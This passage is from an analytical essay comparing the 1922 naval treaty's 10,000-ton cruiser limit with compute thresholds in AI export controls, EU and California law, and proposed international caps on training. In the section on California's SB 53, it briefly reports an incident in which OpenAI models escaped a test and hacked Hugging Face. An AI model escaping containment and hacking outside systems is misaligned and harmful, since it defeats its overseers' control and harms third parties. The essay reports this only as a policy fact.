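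| Japan | *Ibuki* | About 12,000 | Ten 8-inch | Two begun, none completed |
| Japan | B-65 design | 31,400 | Nine 12.2-inch | Never begun |
| Germany | M class | 8,400–9,200 | Eight 5.9-inch | Six planned, none completed |
| Germany | P class | 21,800 | Six 11-inch | Twelve planned, none begun |

Britain never laid down another 8-inch cruiser. That fits its old preference for many cheap ships, but there are other explanations. Wartime yards mostly repeated or adapted the *Fiji* design, which dated from the 8,000-ton limit of 1936, because a new design would have taken time. A contributor to Kenny's discussion adds that after the war the Royal Navy wanted larger light cruisers but could not afford them.

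Japan built the *Aganos* to lead destroyers, which required speed more than guns, and planned the large B-65 ships to fight other cruisers. Germany's P class was for raiding merchant shipping far from home. The limit in the 1922 treaty had kept both navies from building the larger of these types, which could not legally be built as cruisers, but it had allowed the smaller ones.

### What the end of the limits can show

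The war makes later cruisers a poor test of what navies would have built without the limit. Contributors to Kenny's forum discussion note that by 1939 the US Navy already had a fleet of 10,000-ton cruisers, so not every new ship had to be cheap enough to buy in bulk. It also had wartime money and years of experience with the faults of the treaty designs. They say that in 1919–21 it had rejected 12,000-ton cruisers as too expensive to buy in the numbers it needed. A forum is a weak source, but this claim is consistent with what Congress did at the time. Ships of the 1940s also needed radar, more anti-aircraft guns and larger crews to operate them, none of which bears on what an admiral would have wanted in 1924.

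For some navies, the better evidence comes from before the war. Japan moved up from 7,100 tons to 10,000 soon after the treaty and was secretly exceeding the limit by the late 1920s. The limit seems to have made Japanese cruisers larger at first and then restrained their size a little. Britain is the clearest case of a navy that the limit pushed toward larger cruisers. Its leaders tried to lower the limit in 1927, turned to smaller cruisers in 1930 and did not return to the 8-inch type when they could. The US General Board had already requested 10,000 tons in 1920, so the limit made little difference to the size of American cruisers until the late 1930s. France and Italy completed no heavy cruisers after the limits ended, so they provide no test.

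Argentina and Spain, which were outside the treaty, chose different cruisers in the late 1920s. Argentina ordered two 6,800-ton ships with six 7.5-inch guns from Italian yards, while Spain began two 10,000-ton ships with eight 8-inch guns to a British design. Argentina could have had the larger type too, but its neighbours Brazil and Chile had no treaty cruisers, whereas Spain's neighbours France and Italy did. Two countries are too few to prove anything, but we would expect this difference if navies built to the limit because of their rivals rather than because of the figure itself.

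The limit probably narrowed the range of cruiser sizes. Without it, navies in the 1920s might have built more 8-inch cruisers of 7,000 or 8,000 tons and a few of 12,000 or more. The larger ships could have started a race of their own, since any navy that had to face them would have wanted ships to match.

### Treaty cruisers at war

Naval staffs had chosen the 8-inch gun so that a cruiser could damage a weaker opponent while staying out of its range, but few wartime battles were fought that way. Off the Komandorski Islands in March 1943, *Salt Lake City* fought *Nachi* and another Japanese heavy cruiser in daylight for more than three hours, and neither side lost a ship. The deadliest cruiser actions took place at night and at close range. Near Savo Island in August 1942, a Japanese squadron with five heavy cruisers sank the Australian *Canberra*, of the *Kent* class, and three cruisers of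 the well-protected *New Orleans* class. The Japanese ships used torpedoes as well as guns, while the *New Orleans* class had no torpedo tubes.

Undeclared tonnage didn't save the Italian ships. Off Cape Matapan in March 1941, British battleships surprised *Zara* and its sister ship *Fiume* in the dark and wrecked them within minutes from about two miles away, a range at which no cruiser's armour could keep out a 15-inch shell. Hoffman, a Marine Corps major who taught history at the US Naval Academy, defended the naval treaties in a 1991 article for *Proceedings*, the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine. He finds no indication that the extra size of Japan's cruisers affected the outcome of any battle, and credits Japan's early victories around Guadalcanal to tactics, training and weapons. But the weapons depended partly on the extra size, since being so far over the limit helped give *Myōkō*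 room for its many torpedo tubes.

Aircraft and submarines sank most of Japan's heavy cruisers, and Japanese carrier aircraft sank two British treaty cruisers in April 1942. The planners of the 1920s had worried mainly about other cruisers' guns. American heavy cruisers spent much of the war protecting carriers from aircraft and shelling the shore. The two *Alaskas* did the same work after they joined the Pacific war in early 1945, when Japan had already lost most of the cruisers they were built to sink.

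Smaller cruisers could still do the job Corbett had assigned them. In December 1939 *Exeter*, with six 8-inch guns, and two 6-inch cruisers found the German raider *Admiral Graf Spee* off the River Plate in South America. The German ship had 11-inch guns and put *Exeter* out of action, but it then took refuge in Montevideo, and its captain scuttled it rather than face the British again.

### Battleships, carriers and the *Deutschland*

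*Admiral Graf Spee* was itself the product of a limit, the 10,000 tons that the Treaty of Versailles set for Germany's replacement battleships. The 8-inch limit on cruiser guns did not apply to these ships. Designers gave *Deutschland* and its two sister ships six 11-inch guns each and saved weight by welding the hulls and using diesel engines, but all three were still overweight. Germany used the whole allowance because it wanted a much bigger ship, not because it had to match a rival. No other navy had anything similar. The planned P class would have carried the same six 11-inch guns on about twice the tonnage and been 5 knots faster.

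France answered the *Deutschlands* with *Dunkerque* and *Strasbourg*, two battleships of about 26,500 tons, although the treaty allowed 35,000. Naval Gazing describes them as a moderately specialised design, meant mainly to hunt the German ships. Italy then began two battleships that it declared at 35,000 tons, and France went to 35,000 tons for its next class.

Other navies went straight to the battleship limit, because in 1921 they had been planning ships well above it. According to *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994), Britain had intended to build 48,000-ton battlecruisers and gave them up under pressure from Hughes. When the system broke down in the late 1930s, battleships grew again. In 1938 Britain and the United States used an escape clause to permit ships of 45,000 tons. Japan built *Yamato* and *Musashi*, which each weighed 72,000 tons with a full load.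 Hoffman notes that the United States could have matched them but kept its battleships small enough to fit through the Panama Canal, whose locks replaced the treaty as the limit on their size.

Carriers developed differently, because the limit on total tonnage made American ones smaller than the navy would have chosen. *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, which the US Navy converted from unfinished battlecruisers, used 66,000 of the 135,000 tons the treaty allowed it for carriers. That left 69,000, exactly enough for five ships of 13,800 tons. The navy designed its next carrier, *Ranger*, at that size, about half of what the treaty allowed for one ship. It then decided *Ranger* was too small, built two carriers of about 20,000 tons, and used the remaining tonnage for *Wasp*, at 14,700. After the limit on total tonnage ended, it built the *Essex* class at 27,100 tons. Money mattered too. Hoffman points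 out that Congress often refused funds for carriers and that the General Board put them last among its priorities, so in 1936 the country was still more than 50,000 tons under its limit.

The 1922 treaty did not count a ship of 10,000 tons or less as an aircraft carrier, so Japan designed *Ryūjō* at about 8,000 tons to get a carrier that would not count toward its total carrier tonnage. The London Treaty of 1930 removed the exemption while the ship was under construction.

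| Ships | Limit on each ship (tons) | Limit on the total | Built under the limits (tons) | Built or planned afterwards (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-inch cruisers, 1922–30 | 10,000 | None | Nearly all about 10,000 or more | *Baltimore* 13,600, *Alaska* 29,771 |
| Battleships | 35,000 | Yes | *Dunkerque* 26,500, most others declared at about 35,000 | American *Iowa* class 45,000, *Yamato* about 64,000 |
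| American carriers | 27,000, or 33,000 for two | 135,000 tons | Two of 33,000, then four of 14,500–20,000 | *Essex* 27,100, *Midway* 45,000 |
| German replacement battleships | 10,000 | Six ships in service | Three of 10,600–12,300 | *Scharnhorst* 32,000, P class 21,800 |

Navies reached these ceilings for different reasons. Germany's armoured ships and most of the battleships reached theirs because the limit was well below what the navy wanted, which required no arms race. The cruiser limit of 1922 was higher than what Japan had chosen and higher than Dreyer's preferred size, but navies built up to it because a rival might use the whole allowance. There was also no limit on total cruiser tonnage, so building a bigger ship did not reduce the number a navy was allowed.

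A limit on total tonnage did not always make navies choose smaller ships. Battleships had such a limit, but most navies still built the largest they could because they expected battleships to fight other battleships in a line. Navies bought smaller ships when they needed to be in many places, as Britain did with its light cruisers. They also did so when the ship's own strength mattered less. Carriers, for example, fought mainly with their aircraft, and the US Navy at first thought five small carriers would be more useful than two or three large ones.

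### Whether the competition moved or shrank

Many writers hold that the treaties shifted naval competition to other types of ship without ending it. Ernest May recounts in the foreword to Goldstein and Maurer's book that the political scientist Hedley Bull made this case to nuclear negotiators in 1973. Bull argued that the limits on big-gun ships had stimulated work on alternatives, particularly carriers and submarines, and that a treaty covering only intercontinental nuclear weapons could have a similar effect. Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, a security think tank, writes in Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012) that the Washington Treaty "re-channeled" shipbuilding into heavy cruisers and submarines. He calls the ten-year pause in battleship building a fiction. The naval historian Stephen Roskill, quoted in Costlow's *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*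 (2022), concluded that the conference ensured "a substantial increase in the size and armament" of one class of ship.

The best evidence for this view is that naval officers treated cruisers as replacements for what the treaty had taken away. Costlow cites the historian Sadao Asada's finding that the Japanese navy intended its heavy cruisers as substitutes for battleships. The historian Roger Dingman recounts in a survey for the U.S. Naval Institute that Admiral Edward Eberle, the head of the US Navy, recommended 10,000-ton cruisers in 1925, along with better submarines and more carrier aviation, to make up for the Pacific bases that the treaty ruled out.

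Bruce Berkowitz, a writer on arms control, compares the treaty to price controls, which can stop prices from rising for a while but leave the causes of inflation in place. In the same book, he argues that the treaty may have been irrelevant because domestic politics would have prevented heavy spending on battleships anyway. These claims are hard to combine, because if parliaments were about to stop the battleship race, there was less competition for the treaty to redirect.

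The treaty's defenders reply that the race it prevented was much bigger than the one that followed. In the same collection, John Maurer calls the cruiser competition "much less expensive and provocative" than a battleship race would have been. He reports that before the conference the British government was resigned to building at least eight, and perhaps twelve, new capital ships. Eight ships of 48,000 tons each would have totaled 384,000 tons. The 25 or so treaty cruisers that all five navies had under way in June 1927 totaled about 250,000 tons. Even if the treaty caused all of those cruisers, it prevented more tonnage than it added, provided that Britain would have built the capital ships.

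That last condition is uncertain. Lloyd George's government wanted to cut spending, and Costlow quotes Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, as saying that the country had no chance of completing its plan for sixteen capital ships. But Maurer shows that both governments expected to keep building some large ships even under an agreement, and that Hughes's proposal to stop immediately surprised them. The treaty probably saved less than the full programmes would have cost, but more than Berkowitz allows.

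Hoffman adds that the trouble with cruisers arose because no limit applied to their number. By 1927 Japan had 214,000 tons of modern cruisers built or building, compared with 155,000 for the United States. The 1930 limits on total tonnage stopped that gap from widening, and in 1930–31 Japanese construction fell to its lowest level since the war. Hoffman's point supports limits in general, but it also supports part of the case against the 1922 cruiser limit.

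### Whether the limits bound democracies more

A third group of writers thinks the treaties restrained the United States and Britain more than Japan. May lists Kaufman (*Arms Control During the Pre-Nuclear Era*, 1990) among the political scientists who used the naval treaties to warn against agreements that assumed Soviet leaders would face a constraint like public opinion. Under such an agreement, voters who want lower spending press an elected government to build less than it is allowed, while its rival may face no such pressure.

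In Costlow's account, Congress was reluctant to pay for new ships in the 1920s and 1930s because the next treaty might limit or scrap them. British admirals found it hard to ask for more carriers while politicians were hoping for further cuts. American restraint did not persuade Japan to hold back. By September 1941, Japanese leaders believed that the US Navy would overtake theirs after autumn 1942, which gave them a reason to attack before then. The American naval historian Samuel Eliot Morison had gone further, arguing that the navy would have been better prepared for the war if the United States had never signed a naval treaty.

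Coolidge's request in December 1926 to postpone three cruisers supports part of this. But the limits themselves are hard to blame, because the United States was usually well below them. Krepon cites Henry Stimson, who had negotiated the 1930 treaty and later wrote that Congress and the president, with public support, had prevented the building of warships. In 1936, American plans did not aim to reach the permitted strength until 1942. Roosevelt also persuaded Congress to approve more than a hundred ships in 1934, while the treaties were still in force, so the treaties did not stop a president who wanted to build.

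The treaties also bound Japan, at least for a time. Prime Minister Hamaguchi forced the 1930 limits on an unwilling navy. According to Dingman, some Japanese writers after the war thought the country might have gone on prospering within the system if its politicians had stood up to the admirals. False declarations weakened the restraint but did not remove it, since even the overweight ships counted towards Japan's quota. The critics' case is stronger for the years after 1934, when Japan had announced its withdrawal and Britain and the United States could no longer expect it to keep within the limits. Even Maurer, who defends the 1922 treaty, calls it a serious strategic blunder that the two powers tried to preserve the system instead of treating its collapse as a signal to rearm.

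### Evidence that would separate these views

If the treaty redirected competition, requests for cruisers should have risen once battleships were no longer in the budget. They did not in the United States, where the General Board had asked for thirty large cruisers in 1920, on top of its battleships, and Congress authorised only eight in 1924. Comparing Japanese and British cruiser plans from just before and just after the conference would test this better, because those two navies laid down the first treaty cruisers.

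Whether the treaty saved money depends on what finance ministries would have approved without it, so their papers from 1921 matter more than the admirals' plans. The budget debates would help test the claim about democracies by showing how often legislators rejected ships because a conference was coming and how often they simply wanted to spend less.

Settling whether the 10,000-ton limit started the cruiser race would take other evidence. The most useful would be the British and Japanese staff papers of 1922 and 1923, when both navies chose their first treaty cruisers. If officers justified the ships' size by what rivals were allowed to build, the limit helped cause the race. But the race had already begun if they cited intelligence about foreign plans that predated the treaty, as Dreyer had done in 1921.

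## AI rules that have already shaped designs, 2022 to 2026

Two kinds of AI rule already set numerical thresholds. US export controls limit the performance of the AI chips that American companies may sell to China, and the chipmaker Nvidia has designed products to fit under those limits. Laws in the European Union and California place duties on anyone who trains a model with more than a stated amount of computation. These laws don't prohibit training above the threshold, and there is little sign so far that developers are keeping their models just below it.

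### Training compute

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of simple calculations, and training compute is the total. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers that can have a fractional part. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare training compute to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's performance, in FLOP per second, is then like the car's speed.

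A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations. Ten thousand such chips working together would need 116 days at full speed, or about 290 days if they averaged 40% of that speed.

Training compute, like a ship's displacement, is an imperfect measure of power, but regulators can quantify it. Pistillo and colleagues add that a developer can estimate it before training and others can verify it afterwards. They recommend using a compute threshold only to pick out models that need a closer look, and updating it as the technology changes.

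Compute is also easier to control than displacement. The designers of *Salt Lake City* missed their planned weight by about 900 tons because they could not be sure of it until the ship was nearly finished. A developer can count operations during training and stop at 99% of a threshold. If developers treated a threshold as a limit, their models could cluster more tightly below it than treaty cruisers did below 10,000 tons.

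### Chips built for the export limits

Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that the export controls are meant to keep the chips needed for very large training runs away from US adversaries, particularly China. The United States set performance limits in 2022 and tightened them in 2023. Nvidia made chips for China to fit under one set of limits or the other, including the A800, H800, H20 and RTX 4090D. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes the H20 as specially designed to meet the limits.

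This is the clearest case of an AI rule becoming a design target, but it happened without an arms race. Nvidia already made faster chips, and its Chinese customers wanted as much performance as they could legally get, so any performance left unused below the limit would have made the chip harder to sell. The nearest naval parallel is Germany's *Deutschland*, which used its whole allowance because the navy wanted a much bigger ship. The controls also bind the seller and leave the buyer free to get chips elsewhere. The Washington Treaty's rule on warships built for export was similar.

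The performance limits applied to each chip, much as the 1922 treaty's limits applied to each cruiser, so a customer could make up for slower chips by buying more. Twenty thousand chips at half the speed of those in the example above would also reach 10^26 operations in 116 days, if no time were lost passing data between them. In practice some time is lost, and buying and powering the extra chips adds to the cost.

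Nvidia's H20 fit under the limits, but the Trump administration halted its export in April 2025, then reversed the decision three months later, according to Becher. A chip designed for the export rules could lose its market within months, while navies could plan around the 10,000-ton limit for more than a decade.

The argument is now about the H200, a more powerful chip that Nvidia did not design for China and needs a US licence to sell there. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to approve licences faster. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that between December 2025 and May 2026 his bureau licensed the sale of over 879,000 chips made by Nvidia and its competitor AMD, but that the licence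 records list them as not shipped. In July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

By then China was restricting the chips too. That August it let in the first H200s, for ByteDance and Tencent, under case-by-case import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the United States had licensed up to 100,000 for each company, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Chinese-made chips had meanwhile taken over much of the market. In November Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China even though it had US approval, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national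 security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace".

The allowance of 100,000 chips limits the total, which the earlier performance rules did not. The powers made a similar change in 1930, when they added quotas to the limit on each cruiser. A buyer with a fixed number of chips wants each one to be as fast as the licence permits, just as navies with a quota of heavy cruisers went on building them at 10,000 tons.

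Limits on purchases also don't cover rentals. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* reports that Chinese companies that could not legally buy advanced Nvidia chips could still pay to use them in other countries, until the United States issued a rule against it.

### Legal duties above 10^25 and 10^26

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first training-compute threshold, at 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. By then the EU had adopted its AI Act, with a threshold of 10^25. California's legislature passed a bill with a threshold of 10^26 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 he signed a narrower law, SB 53, with the same threshold. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on the most advanced models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws.

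The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Its provider must evaluate and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Caputo notes that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, qualifies. The European Commission can also apply these duties to a model below the threshold if it decides that the model's capabilities are equally powerful. A developer who stopped at 9 × 10^24 operations to escape the duties might therefore still face them.

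California's duties are lighter. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the National Law Review. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the California Assembly's analysis of the bill describes as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to the same analysis, the law sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they deal with such risks. Breaking these rules carries a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, but there is no penalty for training the model.

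As with standard displacement, much depends on what the measure leaves out. The legal definition in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. A developer therefore cannot get under the threshold by moving work from the first stage of training to the second. The EU counts "cumulative compute used for training", but Caputo doubts that this phrase covers the newer methods of teaching models to reason without stretching it quite far.

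California's definition does not mention the compute a developer uses to run a large model that produces training data for a smaller one. If regulators don't count that compute, it could be like a cruiser's fuel, which made the ship more useful but did not count towards its treaty weight.

The California line may soon move, because the department must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change it. The department has to consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check. The duties may also grow. SB 53 did not cover an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026,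 *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November the state released its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor's office, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Stricter duties would give developers more reason to stay below the line.

### Anthropic's models below 10^26

In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had used less than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that were among the most capable in the world. The disclosure does not establish that Anthropic was keeping its models just inside a legal limit, as navies did with treaty cruisers, although the two cases look similar at first sight.

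A model trained with "less than 10^26" operations need not be close to that number. Britain's *Kent* class cruisers were between 1.3% and 2.5% below the treaty limit, and a model equally close to California's threshold would have used about 9.8 × 10^25 operations. According to a passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, many of the Claude models used "considerably less" than 10^26. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would be like a 3,000-ton cruiser, which would not be evidence that the 10,000-ton limit was a target.

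Kaplan also wrote "most", so some models may be above the line. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably are. That is an outsider's guess, but if he is right, Anthropic crossed the line with the models for which it had the most to gain from more compute. It would also be a "frontier developer" under California law already, since training one model above 10^26 is enough. Keeping its other models below the line would then spare it little more than some reports on individual models.

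The EU threshold supports the same conclusion. At 10^25, it is a tenth of California's 10^26, and it brings heavier duties, so a company choosing its training runs to avoid regulation would want to stay below it. A model can be well under California's threshold and still exceed the EU's. Kaplan gave no figures for individual models, so it is not known how many Claude models exceed 10^25.

Companies have reasons unrelated to the law to train with less compute. Kaplan's explanation, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, is that better algorithms now get more out of each operation. Running costs are another reason, because models trained with more compute are usually larger, and larger models cost more each time a customer uses them. A company with many customers may therefore prefer a smaller model.

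A shortage of money is a less likely reason. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The California bill that Newsom vetoed applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute. If a run of that size costs about $100 million, one quarter's spending would pay for almost a hundred, although much of the money goes to serving customers and running experiments.

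The disclosure is better evidence about the 10^26-operation threshold than about Anthropic's motives. California's department has to recommend a definition of "frontier model" that covers models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". If some of the best models of 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, the present definition does not cover them. Others had assumed much higher figures. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, was still associating leading models with about 10^27 operations on 30 November.

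### What avoidance would look like

Testing whether developers treat a threshold as a limit requires an estimate of how many models they would otherwise have trained above it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) provides one by forecasting how many models developers will have released above each threshold by the end of 2028.

| | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
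| Publicly available in April 2025 | About 30 | 2 |
| End of 2028, median forecast | 165 | 81 |
| End of 2028, 90% interval | 103–306 | 45–148 |

The forecast projects that the total compute used for AI will grow about fourfold a year. It assumes that 40% of this compute goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. It then divides the training compute among models of different sizes in the same pattern as developers did between 2017 and 2023.

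That last step makes the forecast useful here because almost all of the pattern it relies on dates from before developers had a threshold to avoid. Biden's order set the first one in October 2023. In those earlier years, each tenfold band of model size received between 8 and 12.6 times as much total compute as the band below it. Since each model also used ten times as much, the number of models in each band was roughly the same. The forecast fits this pattern, with about 84 models between 10^25 and 10^26 and 81 above.

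If developers were avoiding California's threshold, there should be unusually many models just below 10^26 and unusually few just above. A shortage above the threshold would not be enough to show avoidance, because better algorithms could also cause one by reducing the compute that developers need. But better algorithms would reduce compute for models of all sizes, so they would not produce a cluster at 9 × 10^25. The same test would work at 10^25, where there are more models to count.

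Nobody outside the companies can yet run this test properly, because the companies seldom publish exact figures. Outside estimates are not precise enough to distinguish a model at 9 × 10^25 from one at 1.2 × 10^26, and according to Kaplan the estimates for Claude have usually been too high. The best evidence would be records showing that a company shortened a run or made a model smaller because of the law. Kumar and Manning say their forecast could be too high because the rules might make models above the line less attractive to release, but they do not report any case of this.

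They also consider a line that moves with the technology and covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, whereas the number of new models above a fixed line rises each year. A moving line would be hard to use as a target, since a developer could not know where it would be when training ended. For the same reason, it would conflict with California's aim of letting developers know in advance whether the law covers them.

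Smaller companies are the most likely to keep their models below a compute threshold. Sacks argued that a proposed 10^25 cutoff would impose costs on smaller developers and so favour better-funded ones. A company with one large model and a small legal team might well decide that a little more compute is not worth the added legal duties. California has reduced this problem by reserving its heaviest requirements for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

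### Why the line worked differently for cruisers

The three kinds of rule differ in who they bind and in what it costs to cross the line.

| Rule | Who is bound | Cost of crossing the line | Do rivals have to match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1922 cruiser limit | Five navies | The ship counts as a capital ship | Yes, since a weaker ship may have to fight a stronger one |
| US limits on chips for China | The seller | No sale without a licence | No, the seller goes to the limit to please its customers |
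| EU, 10^25 | Developers who offer models in the EU | Evaluating and reducing risks, reporting incidents | Developers compete, but may go past the line |
| California, 10^26 | Developers covered by state law | Published reports and, for large companies, a safety plan | Developers compete, but may go past the line |

AI companies feel pressure to match one another, as admirals did, because a developer whose model is clearly worse than a rival's can lose customers quickly. But the cruiser limit applied to every navy, so a navy that built a 10,000-ton cruiser knew that no rival could legally build a larger one. A developer who stops at 10^26 operations has no such assurance, because a rival can train with three times as much compute, file the reports and sell a better model. Competition therefore pushes developers past a reporting threshold and gives them no reason to gather below it.

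Different developers also face different rules. Kumar and Manning point out that the EU's rules would not apply to a model trained and offered only in China. In the Washington Treaty, by contrast, the five largest navies accepted the same limit on cruisers.

The consequences of crossing a legal threshold matter more than whether the threshold is formally a ban. The cruiser limit was also partly a classification on paper, since a larger ship counted as a capital ship, but no navy was willing to give up battleship tonnage for another thousand tons of cruiser. In California, a company that crosses the threshold must publish some documents and can be fined up to $1 million if it doesn't, which is about 1% of the cost of a $100 million training run. If governments made the duties burdensome enough, for example by requiring long delays before release, developers would have a reason to stop just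 below the threshold even without a ban.

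## Would rivals build up to a cap on AI?

A ban that covered every developer would be closer to the cruiser limit than the EU and California thresholds are, because each developer would know the most that any rival could legally build. No government has adopted one, so the evidence so far consists of draft treaties, a bill in the US Congress and estimates of how fast AI would improve under a fixed limit.

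### The proposed caps

Scher and colleagues wrote the most detailed draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work on superintelligence until it is safe. The draft would ban training any new model with more than 10^24 operations. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 operations. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 could use only techniques on an approved list and would need approval in advance. The developer would have to show its code and data to an international body, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing.

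The draft would also give governments 120 days to register every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and move it into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24, so a small unregistered cluster could not easily break the ban.

A cap of 10^24 FLOP is below what the best models already use, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it by mid-2025. A run at the cap would cost about a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Treaty as a precedent for setting a limit below the existing maximum, but they are referring to the battleships that navies had to scrap. The treaty's cruiser limit, by contrast, was well above the size of most existing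 cruisers.

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, also sets the ban at 10^24 operations, with regulation starting at 10^21. This draft is stricter because it would prohibit possessing or using models above the line, including many that already exist, and would separately ban human-level AI however little compute it took. *Taking control* (2023) proposes working towards such a treaty by having the United States and Britain adopt national caps first.

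The two drafts also count operations differently. Miotti's definition covers operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers now do most training with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, and they could argue that those operations don't count. Scher and colleagues close that gap by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the total number of operations, whichever is higher. As with standard displacement, the definition partly determines how strict the limit is.

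The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026, would limit what AI systems can do. It would ban superintelligence and any system with a "precursor" trait, meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill lists six such traits, and having any one of them would make a system illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy. One is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that it faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress.

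The wording of these proposals determines whether a developer could legally build up to human level. In the sponsors' summary, the ban covers AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, so a human-level system would be illegal. Cappelletti describes the ban as covering systems that exceed human ability, so human-level AI would be the most powerful anyone could legally build. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence much more narrowly, as AI that can plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Their draft therefore relies on the compute cap to stop development long before that point.

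| Proposal | Limits on inputs | Limits on results |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | No training above 10^24; approval from 10^22; registered chips; restricted research | No superintelligence |
| Miotti | No models above 10^24; regulation from 10^21 | No human-level AI or superintelligence |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Temporary pause on advanced development | No superintelligence; no system with a precursor trait |

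None of the three would limit how many models a developer may train at the cap. The proposal by Scher and colleagues comes closest to a limit on total tonnage, because the governing council of their proposed treaty could restrict how many AI chips factories make each year.

### Why developers would go to the cap

A developer who stopped well short of a compute cap would have a noticeably weaker model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They then related capability to compute with the formula

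C = k ln F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, and b reflects the quality of its algorithms and data. Their average estimate of k is 0.168. Ten times as much compute therefore adds 0.168 × ln 10, or about 0.39 points. The best models were improving by about 0.55 points a year, so a developer who trained at a tenth of the cap would have been about eight months behind.

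The gap would take longer to close under a cap. Ho and colleagues estimate that with compute fixed, better algorithms would add about 0.3 points a year, so gaining 0.39 points would take more than 15 months. A company that far behind would be in a similar position to a navy with 7,000-ton cruisers in 1925. But the navy could argue that building smaller ships let it have more of them, while a company gains little from having more models if customers want the best one.

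Cost would keep almost no AI developer below a cap of 10^24 FLOP. By MIRI's figures, a thousand H100s could complete a training run of that size in about 12 days. Treaty cruisers were expensive enough that Britain built some smaller ones to save money, but the million dollars such a run would cost is a small expense for an AI company. Some smaller developers might stay just below 10^22 FLOP to avoid inspection, since runs of that size would need no approval.

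A cap would also stop the leaders from moving ahead, giving developers behind them a fixed level to reach. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a country outside such an agreement that buys enough chips for one training run at the limit. Even if the country had been far behind, it would then be roughly equal to the leading signatories. Finke assumes a limit high enough to need a large data centre, and notes that the fastest builders have completed one in about four months. At a limit of 10^24, the country would need only a small data centre.

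Once most developers had reached the cap, they would compete on whatever it left out, most obviously algorithms and training data. A company could also let its models reason for longer before answering. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) says this can add new capabilities without a new training run. The company could also train more often. The compute for a single run at 10^26 would be enough for a hundred at 10^24, which it could use as experiments to find better methods. Similarly, the French navy could not make *Algérie* heavier than *Duquesne*, so it looked for lighter engines and a better hull.

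### What a fixed cap would allow after three years

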